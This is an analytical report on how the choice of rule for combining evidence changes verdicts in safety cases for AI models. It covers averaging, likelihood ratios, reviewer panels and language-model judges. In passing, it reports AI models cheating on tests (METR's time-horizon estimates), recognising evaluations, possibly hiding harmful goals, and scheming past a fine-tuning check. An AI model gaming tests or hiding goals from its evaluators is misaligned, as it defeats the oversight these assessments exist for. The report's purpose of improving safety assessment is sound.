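A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as deception, from activity inside the model. Assessors who agree on every figure in the table can still reach different verdicts:

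| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the findings | 4 for, 2 against | Favourable |
| Add the scores | 5 − 3 | +2, favourable |
| Add the scores, with objections counting double | 5 − 6 | −1, unfavourable |
| Multiply the ratios from even odds, treating all six as independent | 4 × 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 4 | 80% confidence |
| Multiply the ratios, with test recognition weakening the test results | 1.5 × 2 × 1/3 = 1 | 50% confidence |
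| Veto | Two objections unresolved | Not established |

Counting, adding and the veto use the same judgements and differ only in how they combine them. An assessor might double the weight of objections because approving a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. That is a good reason to demand more confidence before release, but it doesn't make the unauthorised action stronger evidence of a hidden goal. A reader who sees only the score of −1 can't tell whether it is negative because of the evidence or because of the assessor's caution.

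The fall from 80% to 50% comes instead from a judgement about dependence, which counting and adding don't require. The formula stays the same. The audit, the probes and the written reasoning all come from tests, and together they have a ratio of 12 if they are independent. An assessor who thinks the model recognised many of the tests might cut this to 1.5. She would then drop the separate ratio of 1/2 for test recognition, because the 1.5 already allows for it. Keeping both would count the same doubt twice and give 33%.

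The assessors also need a threshold. Four findings support the claim and two count against it, but 80% confidence still leaves a one in five chance that the model has a hidden harmful goal, which most people would find unacceptable. Graydon and Holloway found that few of the twelve methods they reviewed specify how to turn the final figure into a decision. Without such a procedure, readers do not know whether 80% is enough.

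Investigating a finding can matter as much as changing the rule. Suppose the team shows that an ambiguous instruction caused the unauthorised action, and removes that finding from the table. The sum rises from 2 to 4, and the percentage rises from 80% to 92%. Under the veto rule the claim is still not established, because nobody has resolved the problem of test recognition.

### How Graydon and Holloway tested twelve methods

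Graydon and Holloway looked for cases where a published method gives an implausible answer. They tried to reproduce each method's own example, then changed some of the inputs. They kept the original weights and formulas where possible, so that nobody could dismiss a bad result as a misuse of the method.

They list ten of the twelve examples as reproduced, though some only partly. In one case they found the missing parameters by trial and error, and in another they could recalculate only one part of a network. They matched the figures published by Duan and colleagues only by repeating an error, which that team confirmed when asked. If specialists need this much effort to reproduce a result, an ordinary reader is unlikely to see how the rule affected it.

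They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. The other three could still be unsound. Two had no reproducible worked example, and the third had an example too unclear to vary.

A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong but doesn't show how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still work better than the alternatives on average. However, they point out that only experiments or historical studies could show this, and that the people proposing these methods had mostly offered a single illustrative example.

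### A worthless proof among twenty

Ayoub and colleagues' method averages the support for separate hazards. In Graydon and Holloway's example, a system has 21 hazards. A formal proof covers each of the first twenty, with a sufficiency of 0.8, and other analysis and testing cover the last. The top-level claim has a sufficiency of 0.801. They then suppose that engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that its proof shows nothing, and lower that proof's sufficiency to 0.05. The sufficiency of the top-level claim falls only to 0.765, and the method still accepts the argument.

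Other rules treat the same inputs very differently, if we read the sufficiency figures as confidences:

| Rule | All twenty proofs sound | One proof worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.0006 |
| Weakest link | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Both arguments pass under the averaging rule and fail under the product rule. Only the weakest-link rule clearly separates them, but it would give the same 0.05 if ten of the proofs were worthless.

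Graydon and Holloway found a problem with Cyra and Górski's method, which multiplies beliefs when a claim depends on all of its subclaims. They imagined an assessor who was sure that engineers had dealt with four of twenty hazards, and had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about the other three. The method gave her very low confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same verdict when she was sure about nineteen hazards but had almost no evidence on the twentieth. Any threshold that rejected the system with almost no evidence on one hazard would therefore also reject the one with ordinary small doubts about sixteen.

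### Outvoting the evidence against a claim

Averaging can also hide direct evidence of danger. In another version of the 21-hazard argument, the last hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows, according to operational records. Dempster's rule combines the evidence for that hazard's own claim, and the claim's sufficiency falls sharply, from 0.815 to 0.326. One level up, the claim is one of 21 that are averaged, so the top-level figure falls only from 0.801 to 0.777.

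With Duan and colleagues' method, weak supporting evidence can put belief ahead of disbelief when two strong findings conflict. Graydon and Holloway suppose a proof that the software is correct, with 0.95 belief, and a failed test, with 0.95 disbelief. The claim that the software works then has 0.49 belief and 0.49 disbelief. Adding a code inspection that found no problem, with 0.60 belief and 0.40 uncertainty, changes this to 0.51 belief and 0.47 disbelief. But the test may have failed because of a wrong compiler setting, which neither a proof about the source code nor an inspection of it would reveal. In that case, the inspection raises belief in the claim even though it has no bearing on why the test failed.

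Denney and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. One premise in their example is that an aircraft's pitot probe, which measures airspeed, rarely fails. Graydon and Holloway changed this premise to say that engineers had seen the probe fail too often. The most probable level of confidence in the safety claim dropped only from "high" to "medium", because the probe has a quarter of the total weight in Graydon and Holloway's reconstruction. No weight can represent the aircraft's dependence on the probe.

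Graydon and Holloway do not think masking necessarily makes a method useless. A failed test can have a harmless cause, such as a mistake in the test procedure. But they worry that a good total gives the team an excuse not to find out why the test failed.

### Splitting and double-counting

Engineers choose how finely to divide hazards. They can list nine similar dangers as nine hazards or as one, and because this choice changes neither the system nor the evidence, it should have little effect on confidence in safety.

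With equal weights, it can depend on it heavily. Suppose a claim rests on two subclaims, held with 95% and 50% confidence. The average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, the average becomes (10 × 95 + 50) / 11, or 90.9%. (These figures are invented.)

Graydon and Holloway found the same effect in Yamamoto's method, where scores run from −2 to 2. In their example, engineers have dealt with nine of ten hazards, so each of the nine scores 2. The engineer responsible for the tenth thinks it probably remains, so it scores −1. The ten scores average 1.7. Averaging this with a score of 2 for the completeness of the hazard list gives 1.85, close to "strongly satisfied". If the engineers had defined those nine hazards as a single hazard, the final score would have been 1.25, or "satisfied".

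They also report a complete reversal under Ayoub and colleagues' method, but it appears to come from an arithmetic slip. When they merge nineteen of the 21 hazards into one, the published sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079, and the argument becomes unacceptable. Three hazards remain, with sufficiencies of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.815. The published 0.079 is their total, 1.665, divided by the original 21 hazards, whereas dividing by 3 gives 0.555. This correction lowers uncertainty from the published 0.868 to about 0.07, which is far below the sufficiency, so the argument still passes Ayoub and colleagues' informal test. The choice of scope still changes sufficiency by 0.21, but it does not reverse the verdict.

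Splitting a single finding can change the result too. Suppose the developer in the six-item example runs no new tests but reports the behavioural audit as four audits, one for each set of scenarios, and scores each +2. The count becomes 7 to 2, and the sum rises from 2 to 8. With objections counted double, the sum rises from −1 to 5.

Splitting one audit into four does not change the combined likelihood ratio if the assessor estimates each ratio given the results already counted. Four ratios of about 1.41 multiply to 4, the same as the single audit's ratio. If she gives all four audits a ratio of 4 and treats them as independent, they multiply to 256, and her confidence in the claim is 99.6% instead of 80%. The multiplication is correct, but she has counted much of the evidence four times. Splitting affects a veto less, because extra favourable findings do not close an objection.

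Graydon and Holloway suggest an experiment to show how serious the problem is in practice. Researchers would ask several people to each write a safety argument for the same system, then apply one method to all the acceptable arguments. If the results differed substantially, the method would be too sensitive to how people happen to write arguments.

### Two faults in the formulas

Some bad results are not caused by averaging. Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian network gives 89% confidence that a system is safe, based partly on 85% confidence that engineers have a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway changed that 85% to 99.9%, confidence in safety was 89.996%. When they changed it to 0.1%, which means being almost certain that the engineers had missed hazards, confidence in safety was still 86.404%.

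The fault lies in one probability table, which Zhao and colleagues themselves called "very arbitrary". Even if the hazard list is incomplete, the table gives at least an 80% chance that the premises are adequate. The assessor also has 90% confidence that engineers eliminated the known hazards. Confidence in safety therefore can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, whatever she thinks of the list. (The published inputs seem to give about 75% in the pessimistic case rather than 86%, but the floor is there either way.)

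The order in which numbers are combined can matter as much as the formula. One pattern in the method of SERENE, a research project on Bayesian networks for safety, estimates how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, then combines the two. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure rates and the same four severities. In the good system the worst failures are the rarest, and in the bad system they are the most common. Multiplying each rate by its own severity and adding the results gives an expected harm of about 1 for the good system (published as 10) and 1,000,000 for the bad one. SERENE's pattern rates the two systems identically because it pools the rates and the severities separately before combining them.

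### Does Assurance 2.0 avoid these results?

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that the counterexamples do not affect their 2025 method. They can cite its risk weights for separate hazards and its rule that probabilities come last. If we apply the method to each counterexample, their claim mostly holds, but some of the problems reappear in a milder form.

An assessor who knows that the worthless proof has the wrong premises must record a defeater, which blocks the top-level claim before anyone calculates an average. This deals with the published case but would not deal with a subclaim that the assessor accepts with little confidence and no specific objection. If nineteen subclaims of equal weight have 95% confidence and one has 60%, the average is still 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to look at how confidence is distributed across the argument, which would reveal the 60%, but a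 reader who has only the average would miss it.

**Outvoted counter-evidence.** Operational records that contradict a claim are also a defeater, so they block the claim. But if the team accepts the problem as a residual doubt, it can drop out of the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors ignore accepted doubts at the numerical stage, on the grounds that the risk is negligible, or give each doubt a confidence figure and include it. If the team wrongly judges the problem negligible and ignores it, the problem gets no weight, whereas it lowered the total by 0.024 in Ayoub and colleagues' average.

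**Splitting.** Risk weights stop an average from changing when a subclaim is split into parts. If the 95% subclaim covers half of the risk, each of its ten parts covers a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%. This works only if the assessor divides the old weight among the parts instead of giving each part a new one. The other rules need similar care. Under the product rule, ten parts with 95% confidence each would give only 60%, so the assessor would have to recognise that each part deserves about 99.5%. Under the product of doubts, somebody who presents one 50% argument as ten independent ones gets 99.9%. The only protection is the side-claim that the arguments are independent, which the assessor has to recognise as false.

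In Assurance 2.0, the completeness of the hazard list would be a side-claim, and the assessor's confidence in it would be multiplied by her confidence in the rest of the argument. If she had 90% confidence in everything else, the top-level figure would be 89.9% with 99.9% confidence in the list and 0.09% with 0.1% confidence. The result is certainly sensitive enough to her confidence in the list, and may be too sensitive, since a system can be safe even if nobody has listed all its hazards. But 0.09% is a much more sensible measure of what the argument has established than 86%. An assessor with so little confidence in the list should have raised a defeater anyway.

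Bloomfield and Rushby's method handles extreme cases well, where something is plainly wrong and somebody has noticed. It offers less protection against moderate doubts and false independence. It also has the assessor pick a rule for each step, a choice the older methods did not offer.

### A reversal in real medical data

In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (1999), Peter Jüni, Anne Witschi, Ralph Bloch and Matthias Egger used real evidence to test whether the choice of scoring rule matters. They took 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in surgical patients. Some trials favoured the newer form, low-molecular-weight heparin, more than others did. When results differ like this, reviewers often trust the better trials more, so they need a way to identify them.

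Jüni and colleagues found 25 published scales for scoring the quality of a trial. The scales cover different features, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and weight them differently. With each scale, the team scored all 17 trials, split them into high and low quality, and compared the results of the two groups.

Some of the scales led to opposite conclusions. On six of them, the high-quality trials showed no significant advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality ones did. On seven others, the pattern was reversed. The two groups gave similar results on the remaining twelve. A reviewer who relied only on high-quality trials could therefore have recommended the newer drug or not, depending on which published scale she picked.

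This reversal occurred with real trials and with scales that other researchers had seriously proposed. It does not show which scale was right, because nobody had an independent answer to compare them with. Changing the scale changed which trials were trusted, but the method of pooling them stayed the same. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides how much weight to give an outside laboratory's test.

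Jüni and colleagues found that total quality scores had no significant relationship with the size of the drug's effect, but one individual feature of the trials did. Trials where the people judging the outcome knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by about 35% on average. The researchers recommended that reviewers examine the important features one by one instead of adding them into a score.

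### Three time horizons for one AI model

A measurement of an AI model can change just as much depending on how evaluators treat one disputed kind of result. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to decide how to treat attempts in which the model cheated. Depending on that choice, the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust.

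Evaluators can count a cheating attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success, and their estimate of the model's ability will generally rise in that order. Each choice suits a different question. If a company wants to know how much honest work the model can do unsupervised, a cheating attempt is a failure. If a safety case argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous, counting the attempt as a failure could be badly misleading, because getting round the rules of a test also takes ability.

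The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, even before anyone combines the time horizon with other evidence. Whether this difference reverses a verdict depends on the claim. If a developer claimed that the model could not reliably do tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week, the 11.3-hour estimate would support the claim and the other two would contradict it. If the limit were 300 hours, the two lower figures would support the claim, and "more than 270" would leave it open.

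### Accuracy when the right answer is known

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared rules on scientific claims that already had correct labels. A language model read the five most relevant sentences from the source of each claim. For each sentence, it gave the probability that the sentence supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. The researchers then combined the same probabilities in three ways:

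- adding up support and contradiction across all five sentences, weighted by relevance, which scored 0.724
- taking the strongest support and the strongest contradiction found in any sentence, which scored 0.645
- using only the most relevant sentence, which scored 0.571.

The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every label equally, so a rule cannot score well just by getting the most common label right. Since the model's judgements were the same each time, the differences come from the rules and their thresholds. The test had only 166 claims, and Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose the best threshold for each rule on those same claims, so all three scores are probably somewhat too high.

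The winning rule then scored only 0.316 on a larger test of 2,035 claims. It labeled only 37% of them correctly, while answering "not enough evidence" every time would have been right for 50%.

The rule failed because it ignores neutral probabilities and compares only support with contradiction. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. Support made up 55% of the remainder, just above the threshold of 52%, so the rule returned "support". It made similar errors on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence. The small test could not have revealed the problem, because all 166 of its claims had enough evidence for a definite answer.

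The two losing rules compare the probability of support or contradiction directly with a threshold, so they would have returned "not enough evidence" when all five sentences were mostly neutral. They might well have outperformed the winning rule on the larger test, but Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did not try them there. A rule that works well on clear cases may be a poor choice for a new AI model, where the correct verdict is often "not enough evidence".

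They also tested a cautious rule that resembles a veto. A second, more capable language model judged each claim, and the system answered "support" or "contradict" only if both models agreed, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. This lowered the scores of all three models they tried in the second role. The best, Qwen3, fell from 0.794 to 0.739. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong answers but overturned 133 right ones.

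Part of the reason is that the first model was a poor judge, and the rule let it block a better model's verdicts. When it agreed with Qwen3, the shared answer was right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 alone, but they agreed on only 31% of the claims. The scoring also matters, because macro-F1 does not count a false "support" as worse than an unnecessary "not enough evidence", while a safety assessor usually would. Even by that standard, the rule would have gained little with Qwen3, whose "support" verdicts were right 94% of the time with or without it. With Mistral, the weakest of the three, the rule raised that figure from 75% to 82%.

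These results show that changing only the rule can change accuracy, but they are weak evidence about which rule would suit a safety case. Each claim in the study had a single source text and an existing label. A safety case has many different kinds of evidence, and the correct verdict may not be known for years.

### What nobody in these studies has tested

None of these studies varied the combination rule on a real safety case for a frontier AI model. Barrett and colleagues came closest with their incident-response example, where the sum of doubts gives 0 and the product of the three confidences gives 21.8%. However, the example was a fragment of a template with hypothetical inputs.

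The experiment would take fairly little work. Researchers could take the findings from a published risk report, have assessors judge each finding and its dependence on the others, and then apply several rules to the same set of judgements. They would learn how often the verdict reverses and which findings cause it. To learn which rule is right, they would also need to include claims that somebody can later check, such as whether outside testers will break a particular safeguard within three months of release.

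## What changes when several reviewers or language models do the weighing?

So far, this report has assumed that a single assessor applies each combination rule. In practice, several people usually review a safety case, and some researchers now ask language models to help. When there are several reviewers, they need a further rule for combining their judgements. A language model can give a verdict without any stated rule, and details such as the layout of its input can change that verdict.

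### Three reviewers and two premises

Suppose a safety case needs both a sound capability test and an alignment audit sensitive enough to catch misconduct. Three reviewers vote:

| Reviewer | Is the test sound? | Is the audit sensitive? | Does the case hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of reviewers can accept each premise of an argument while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it from an older puzzle about courts with several judges. They proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows every consistent set of individual opinions, gives all reviewers the same say and decides every proposition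 in the same way.

The panel therefore has to choose whether to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which approves this case, or vote only on the conclusion, which rejects it. Voting on the conclusion is more cautious, because any majority that accepts the whole case must also accept each premise. With three premises, voting on the premises can even approve a case that all three reviewers reject. If each reviewer rejects a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one.

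Voting on the conclusion leads a panel to approve fewer unsound cases than voting on each premise, but also to reject more sound ones. Suppose a case depends on two premises, and three reviewers decide by majority vote. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of the others. If both premises are true, the panel approves the case 61% of the time by voting on premises and 49% of the time by voting on the conclusion. If exactly one premise is false, it wrongly approves the case 17% of the time by voting on premises and 11% by voting on the conclusion. The panel should choose its procedure before anyone votes, because otherwise the chair can pick the verdict by picking the procedure.

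Under Assurance 2.0, the panel would treat B's doubt about the audit and C's doubt about the test as two defeaters, and would hold the case until somebody resolved them. This makes better use of the disagreement than counting either set of votes, since B may know something about the audit that A and C have missed.

### Averaging the reviewers' probabilities

Asking for probabilities instead of votes does not remove the need for a rule. Suppose one reviewer has 99% confidence in a safety claim and another has 50%. Their plain average is 74.5%. The panel could instead take the geometric mean of their odds:

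pooled odds = √(odds of reviewer 1 × odds of reviewer 2)

If one reviewer gives a safety claim a 99% probability and another gives it 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, which leaves 25.5% doubt. Taking the geometric mean of their odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, gives √99, or about 9.95 to 1. That is a probability of about 91%, which leaves about 9% doubt. If the panel requires 90% confidence, the claim passes only under the second method.

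The plain average is right if one of the reviewers has the correct probability and the panel has no idea which, but the geometric rule handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both reviewers learn of a failed test that is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If the panel averages first and then updates, the plain average falls from 74.5% to 24.5%. If the reviewers update first, they reach 91.7% and 10%, which average 50.8%. The geometric rule gives 52.5% in either order.

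But the geometric rule gives a lot of influence to anyone with an extreme opinion. If the first reviewer raises her confidence from 99% to 99.99%, a distinction few people can make reliably, the geometric result rises from 91% to 99%, while the plain average rises only to 75%.

Neither rule accounts for why the second reviewer chose 50%. If both reviewers started from 50% and she has not yet looked at the evidence, she has nothing to add and the panel should use 99%. If she has read everything her colleague read and also found a serious fault in the test, the answer should be much closer to 50%. The panel has to ask for her reasons before it pools the estimates. The same applies when a developer surveys its own staff about a model, as Anthropic has done.

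The discursive dilemma also has a numerical version. Suppose one reviewer is certain of the test and 20% confident in the audit, while the other is certain of the audit and 20% confident in the test. Each multiplies the two figures and gets 20% for the case. If the panel averages the reviewers' figures for each premise before multiplying, it gets 60% for each premise and 36% for the case, nearly double either reviewer's figure.

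### The Delphi method with a panel of language models

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another before anyone combines their estimates. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Each expert answers privately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own. They repeat this until the answers settle or they reach the planned number of rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others. The coordinator still needs a rule for combining the final answers.

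Barrett and colleagues built a version in which every expert is a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce the probabilities in a safety case. Their method works as follows:

1. The program sets up 50 copies of the model and gives each one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. It uses a high "temperature", a setting that makes the model's answers more random, to get a range of opinions.
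2. Each copy reads the question and gives a probability from 0% to 100%.
3. If the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 percentage points, the program stops. Otherwise it shows every copy the results of the round and asks again, for up to five rounds.
4. The program takes a weighted average, in which a copy has more weight if its answers varied less between rounds.

The weighting in the last step is questionable. Barrett and colleagues treat a steady forecaster as credible, but a copy that ignores the others' answers will also be steady. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite weight to a copy that never changes its answer.

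They tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions all appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The model panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters (its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened), even though the forecasters could use several months of later news. The panel's members also tended to disagree more on the questions the panel got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

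A forecaster can be well calibrated with very little knowledge. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones will happen. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus, which can improve calibration without helping anyone distinguish true claims from false ones. A developer needs to make that distinction to know which objections to a safety case are sound.

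Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse template and ran the whole procedure ten times. Seven defeaters got probabilities between 62% and 73%. For example, the panel gave 71% to the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% to the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the fine-tuning check, got 19%. The standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

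### Are reproducible estimates accurate?

Barrett and colleagues count the small spread as a benefit of the method, but it shows only how much the answer changes when somebody asks the same model again. The spread could be just as small if every estimate were 30 points too high. All 50 "experts" have the same training and probably share many mistakes, whatever role the program gives them. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that a panel is worth is

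n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the size of the panel and r is the average correlation between its members' errors. With 50 members and a correlation of 0.5, the panel is worth about two independent forecasters.

Seven very different objections got nearly the same probability, which is also suspicious. The model may give about two in three to any objection that sounds reasonable. Researchers could test this by asking the panel about the opposite claim, for example that monitoring will keep up with cyber risks. If the panel gave that about 70% too, neither figure would mean much.

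*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that an overall score can be reproducible even when some of the individual judgements behind it are wrong. In October 2026, Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two other models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then repeated the comparison unchanged, with the temperature at zero. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed. Most of these changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

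Verdicts were much more consistent when the judge gave only a label and its instructions left out the reasoning and several other steps. Repeating this version changed only 5.6% of outcomes, but its verdicts differed from the original version's on 41.6% of prompts, mainly because it declared far more ties. The two versions cannot both be right about those prompts, and the second version's consistency is no evidence that it is better.

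Averaging stabilizes an overall score but does little for a safety case, where one or two findings may decide the verdict. The unstable outcomes were also concentrated among close calls, where a safety panel is most likely to want help. The outcome changed on a rerun for about 43% of prompts that the judge had scored as an exact tie, compared with about 5% of those where it had a strong preference.

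People are not a reliable standard either. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) analysed two safety experts' ratings of defeaters that a language model had written for a car's cruise control and for the machine that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, they gave the same score 56% of the time, compared with about 57% expected by chance.

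Rohlinger and colleagues' solution is to train an automatic classifier on the defeaters the experts agreed on. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84. Such a classifier is useful because it applies one standard consistently. But that score measures only how well it reproduces expert ratings, and where the experts disagree, nobody has established which rating is right.

### Language models as reviewers of assurance cases

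In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on reviewing whole assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Human developers had written the cases, which came from healthcare, cars and computing. Yu and colleagues converted the diagrams into structured text and asked the models for a review under each of four criteria from an industry standard: whether the reviewer can follow the argument, whether its structure is sound, whether its wording is clear and complete, and whether it survives criticism. The last criterion includes looking for defeaters.

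Each model also rated the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt: plain instructions, instructions with steps to follow, and the same steps with a worked example. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. Both found real problems, but the models sometimes invented facts or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Newer models may well do better.

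The reviews were judged on how coherent, useful and informative they were. These measures suit an assistant that suggests problems to a human reviewer, who can ignore a bad suggestion. They do not measure whether a model gives the right weight to evidence on both sides, which it would have to do to produce a verdict.

### Four copies of one record

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave language models a disputed yes-or-no question with two records (short passages of evidence) for one side and one for the other. In a second version, the single record appeared four times. The copies added no information, so they should have made no difference. In a third version, they replaced the three extra copies with three different records for the same side.

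The results below cover 101 claims whose evidence people had sorted by viewpoint. They show the percentage-point increase in how often each model chose the side with the added records.

| Model | Four copies of one record | Four different records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 | 60.9 |

For Qwen3-8B, repeating a record had almost the same effect as adding three new ones, and the difference of 2.2 points could be due to chance. The formulas discussed earlier had the same double-counting problem, but here no assessor decided to count the evidence four times. Across all six models in the study and a second set of 138 questions, four copies shifted decisions by 9 to 52 points.

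Telling the models about the problem did not reliably solve it. Liu and colleagues labelled the copies and told the models to count records from the same source only once. This reduced the effect by about 11 points in Mistral-7B but slightly increased it in Qwen3-8B.

Splitting a text into more records can make language models give it more weight. When Liu and colleagues presented the same 160 words from one source as four records instead of one, the probability the models gave to the side those words supported rose by 10 to 33 points. Some of this increase came from the extra headings and labels. In a test that kept those constant, the increase was 1 to 10 points, and in two of the eight comparisons it could have been due to chance.

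Safety documents are repetitive. A developer may describe one favourable test in the summary, the main text, an appendix and a blog post, while an outside laboratory's finding appears once. A model that reads all of these could give the favourable test far too much weight, even if nobody intended it. The six models tested were small, and the questions were simpler than a safety case, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

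### Two scales for the same 30,000 outputs

A developer may also use a language model to turn raw transcripts into findings before anyone weighs them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether models showed signs of knowing they were being tested. The researchers collected 30,000 outputs from ten versions of open models, using prompts from an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored every output twice, once on a scale of 0 to 3 and once on a scale of 0 to 100.

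The table gives the share of outputs that scored above zero for four of the models:

| Model | Scale of 0 to 3 | Scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Olmo3-7B Think | 3.2% | 57.6% |
| Olmo3-32B Think | 6.1% | 59.8% |

An assessor using the first scale would conclude that Olmo3-7B Think rarely shows evaluation awareness. One using the second would find signs of it in more than half of the outputs and might discount the whole set of tests. Even for the Qwen models, where the totals are similar, the two judges mostly flagged different outputs. Kappa was no higher than 0.09 for any of the ten versions.

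The two sets of instructions differed in four ways, including the range of numbers. The judge using the 0–3 scale had a definition for every score and an instruction to choose the lower score if in doubt. The other judge had definitions only for 0 and 100, and no such instruction. A score of 3 required the model to change its answer because it thought it was being tested, while 100 required only explicit awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time, so the range of numbers alone may have had little effect.

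Heidari and colleagues then read 80 outputs that had scored 0 on the first scale and at least 75 on the second. Only four explicitly mentioned being tested. Most of the others discussed the role that the prompt had assigned, such as a manager explaining why a shop was closing. This suggests that the 0–100 judge was measuring the wrong thing, although they did not check either judge against human raters. They also write that the choice of scale makes little difference to their findings. That is true of their finding that a model's internal signals do not predict its score, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the scales' results of 3% and 58% for the same outputs.

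### Checks on a model that weighs both sides

These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's overall verdict on a set of documents. It is safer to have the model look for objections and contradictions, then have people judge each one and combine them under a stated rule. If a developer does use a model for the final weighing, several simple checks can expose the problems above.

The developer should run the model once with every copy of a finding and once with only one record per source. If the verdict changes, repetition was affecting it. Software can find exact copies, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, methods that compare wording missed every case where one source had been rewritten in different styles. A method that compares meaning found them all, though the texts followed simple templates. Merging separate sources is also a mistake. When Liu and colleagues put four of them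 into one record, the sources lost 9 to 32 points of influence even though their wording stayed the same. Somebody who knows where each finding came from should therefore check the grouping.

The developer should run the language model twice, showing it the supporting evidence first in one run and the opposing evidence first in the other. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, splitting evidence from independent sources into four records raised its influence on Qwen3-8B by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other. The average was a drop of only 4 points, so the developer should report both results as well as their average.

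The developer should ask for the verdict on at least two scales while keeping the definitions and the rule for doubtful cases the same. It should then change the definitions separately. If the results differ, people need to read a sample of the disputed outputs, as Heidari and colleagues did.

The developer should also run every version more than once without changes, as Yorke recommends, to check whether the difference between two scales or two orders is larger than the difference between identical runs.

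A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because they test only whether its verdict is stable. To test accuracy, the developer could plant a known flaw in an otherwise sound case, such as scores from the wrong version of the system being assessed, and see whether the verdict changes. The developer could also add a harmless detail of similar length, which should not change the verdict.

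## How do AI developers' risk reports reach their overall verdicts?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports that set out evidence for and against the safety of its models and end with a verdict such as "very low but not negligible". Its staff choose the verdict by judgement, without a numerical calculation. They state many of their intermediate judgements, so outsiders can follow most of the reasoning. METR has reviewed several of these assessments, and has more than once accepted the verdict while disagreeing with parts of the argument.

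### From the pilot report to Claude Opus 4.6

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic calls this danger sabotage. For example, a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with safety research in a way that makes a later disaster more likely.

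*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people. The usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control proved inadequate, because current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Two groups of reviewers, one inside Anthropic and one at METR, disagreed with details or framing but agreed with the conclusion.

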